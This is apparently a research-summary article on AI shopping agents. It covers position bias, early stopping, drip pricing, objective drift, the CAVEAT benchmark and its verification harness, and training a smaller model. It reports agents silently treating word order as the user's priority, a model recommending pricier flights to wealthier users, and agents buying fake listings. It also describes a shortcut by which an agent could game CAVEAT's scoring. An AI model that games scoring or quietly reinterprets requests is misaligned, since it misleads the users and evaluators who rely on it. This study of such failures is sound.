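Other experiments suggest that both things happen. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where businesses send offers to AI assistants, the first offer to arrive had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business's position in a list of search results mattered much less. In certain conditions, some models accepted the first offer every time, without waiting for others to compare. In one shopping example from *MemoryArena* (2026), GPT-5-mini bought the first moisturiser it opened for $19.99, while two other models looked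 at five and paid $13.45.

Yet position also affects choices when agents can see every product at once. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed agents eight products on one screen and shuffled their positions. All three models they analysed favoured the top row. They estimate that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner and about five times as often in the middle of the top row. At a fixed position, a "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, so the advantage of a sponsored slot seems to come from its place on the page.

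Some evidence suggests that people behave differently. *The Power of Rankings*, by Raluca Ursu of New York University, used data from an experiment that varied the order of online search results. Hospitality Net reports that a high rank changed what people looked at but did not necessarily affect their purchases directly. CAVEAT has no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have left page one.

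### Late prices and stated order

Some agents found the best product and then rejected it. Li and colleagues identified 23 such episodes in which the agent misread, forgot or misjudged a decisive fact. Most often it confused the list price with the price it would pay.

Sellers who use drip pricing create this confusion deliberately. Suppose a shopper wants the cheapest laptop with 16 GB of memory. The results show laptop A "from $690" and laptop B at $740. The $690 price is real, but it is for the 8 GB version, and the page for laptop A lists the 16 GB version at $790. An agent that compares only the prices in the results buys A and overpays by $50.

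With only this mechanism switched on, GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle model of its family, made 35 wrong purchases in 60 attempts at low effort, all of them the drip-priced product. Sorting by price doesn't help if the site sorts by the base price. The agent has to open the page of each product whose base price is low enough to compete. It can skip any product with a base price above $740, provided that upgrades never reduce the price.

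Li and colleagues also tested whether agents kept to requests that gave two preferences without ranking them, such as a laptop with low weight and long battery life. On the large catalogues, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort attempted each task ten times with the preferences in each order. It never found the best product and never went past page three. When preference A came first, 45 of 50 purchases were the best on A among the products the agent had inspected. When preference B came first, 41 of 50 were the best on B. The agent often said the user wanted to prioritise whichever preference came first.

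Li and colleagues call this objective drift. Stopping early probably causes part of it. One product in the catalogue was better than every other suitable product on both preferences, so an agent that found it would have had no trade-off to make. Among the few products on the first pages, the lightest laptop and the one with the longest battery life were usually different machines, so the agent had to choose between them. Using the order of the words to decide was defensible, but it would have been better to tell the user about the choice.

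Agents can also reinterpret a request that states only one preference. *„I ty, Brutusie?”*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon in which users with different financial profiles made identical requests. When asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended a $336 ticket to a wealthy user and a $128 ticket to a poorer one.

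### Evidence before stopping

Li and colleagues used their diagnosis to design CAVEAT-Harness, an addition to Browser Use, the software that connects a model to a browser. CAVEAT-Harness instructs the agent to work as follows.

1. Before browsing, the model converts the request into a written specification. This lists the hard requirements, the preferences, and only those priorities that the user actually stated. It stays fixed until the end.
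2. The agent inspects products with ordinary browser actions and keeps known, unknown and conflicting facts apart. A missing fact that could change the result blocks the purchase.
3. The agent collects evidence that it has covered all the available products. If the results page gives a total, the agent quotes it. If there is no total but a menu lists every page from 1 to the last, the agent goes through all of them without changing the query, filters or sort order. It removes duplicates and quotes the menu.
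4. The agent excludes a product only if it fails a hard requirement or if another suitable product is at least as good on every preference and better on one. It submits whatever remains to a verification tool.
5. If the tool approves a choice, the agent rereads the exact product on the screen and then buys it.

The third step requires the main part of a certificate for an optimality claim, and the total number of results is the denominator for measuring coverage. The tool has no access to the hidden catalogue, so it relies on the shop's total or page menu being correct. Agents don't have to call the tool, but Li and colleagues observed that agents sometimes searched more widely just because it was available.

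In the steered shops, the harness raised GPT-5.6-Terra's score on the retail tasks from 11.7% to 66.7%. On the large catalogues, it raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 0% to 80% (12 purchases in 15 attempts).

Li and colleagues tested whether the gain came simply from making agents work longer. They put much the same advice into the agent's instructions but left out the specification and the tool. Agents then took 1.9 times as many steps as the unassisted ones, close to the harness's 2.3 times, but success reached only 30.0% on the retail tasks and 13.3% on the large catalogues. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that run research projects. With changed instructions, the agent still stopped after one shallow pass, but it kept searching when an outside program could refuse to let it finish.

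On the large catalogues, the verification tool alone reached 66.7% (10 purchases in 15 attempts) and the specification alone 6.7% (1 in 15). Requiring the agent to account for products it hadn't seen evidently mattered much more there than giving it the request in writing.

Agents with the harness took 2.3 times as many steps and 2.6 times as long as agents without it. If the step ratio holds for Terra on the retail tasks, the harness reduces the number of steps per correct purchase. Without the harness, Terra succeeds so rarely that it needs about 8.5 attempts per correct purchase, while with the harness a correct purchase would take as many steps as about 3.4 of those attempts.

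A ratio of 2.3 also seems low for a search of 88 pages. Turning every page would take at least 88 steps at one page per step, so a ratio of 2.3 would require an agent that buys from page one to take at least 38 steps, and it probably takes far fewer. The average may mainly reflect the smaller shops. Agents could also have filtered by the hard requirements first and searched a much shorter list, which the rules allow. Filtering is safe in CAVEAT because every product record is complete, but a real shop's records may have gaps.

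### Teaching a smaller model to keep looking

The harness helped Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model that people can run on their own machines, very little. On the 16 retail tasks that didn't involve laptops, the harness raised the share of attempts in which the model bought the best product from 0% to 4.2%. Following the procedure takes a long series of correct actions, which the model often couldn't complete.

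Li and colleagues therefore trained the smaller model further, in two stages. First, GPT-5.6-Sol used the harness in a separate, simpler shop, and the smaller model learned to imitate its actions from only those attempts that ended with the best product and contained no invalid actions. The smaller model then attempted CAVEAT's four laptop tasks itself. At each step, GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the action it would have taken, and the smaller model trained on those corrections. This second stage teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes, because a stronger model's good examples rarely contain such mistakes.

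With the harness, the trained model, CAVEAT-27B, bought the best product in 11 of 48 attempts (22.9%). On four tasks in lodging shops, a type it had never trained on, it succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts, compared with none before training.

The filter on the training examples is stricter than one that accepts any product meeting the hard requirements. The researchers could apply it only because they had built the practice shop and knew its best product. They didn't train a second model on examples chosen with the looser filter, so we can't tell how much the stricter one contributed. That comparison would directly test what agents learn from a verifier that accepts a product even when a better one is available.

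Training on verified attempts doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist steering. Microsoft's browsing model Fara1.5-27B, which was trained this way, bought the best product in 81.7% of control episodes in the retail shop but in only 3.3% of steered ones.

### From simulated shops to real ones

CAVEAT measures what happens when a shop's interests conflict with the shopper's, but doesn't estimate how often they do. The favoured products never include the best one. This exclusion would change little if a shop promoted six of its 70 products at random, because the best would be among them only about 9% of the time. But real promotion isn't random, and sellers of good products may advertise more, in which case buying from the top of the page would do less harm than it does in CAVEAT. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) raises the opposite possibility for Amazon, where sponsored results can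 push better ones down the page.

CAVEAT also simplifies shopping by making one product the best on every preference. Allouah and colleagues point out that shopping has no single right product, and in most real shops the lightest laptop isn't also the cheapest. Having a single best product makes scoring unambiguous, because differences in taste can't explain an agent's failure. But an agent that succeeds may still handle real trade-offs badly.

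Because one product wins on every preference, an agent trained on CAVEAT's scoring could also learn a shortcut. It could sort by final price and take the first laptop that meets every hard requirement, since that laptop would also be the lightest and have the longest battery life. The agent would do well on the benchmark but would ignore weight and battery life in a real shop. A designer could prevent this by including tasks with several defensible choices and rewarding the agent for presenting all of them.

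CAVEAT is probably too easy in one respect. Li and colleagues left out false information, such as invented reviews, so that failures would reflect how agents handle true facts. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes a test in which nine more recent models each chose among ten listings, including an obvious fake. The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it came first and 34% of the time otherwise. Results differed widely between models. GPT-6.1 Sol bought the fake in 22% of attempts, and Claude Opus never did.

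CAVEAT also assumes that only the shop has a stake in the choice, but agents' developers are starting to have one too. Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (2026) reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, has begun a trial in which it pays an agent's developer 0.3% of an order for a promoted product, and stores can add more. A developer paid this way would have less reason to install a harness that keeps the agent searching past the promoted products.

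Finally, the harness needs a catalogue whose last page an agent can identify. Each of CAVEAT's large catalogues has 88 pages, and an agent can confirm that it has seen the last one. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* describes a connection that lets agents search more than a billion products and returns a ranked list for each request. The article's tests used the top 20 results. An agent can tell which of those 20 is cheapest, but it has no total to quote or last page to reach.
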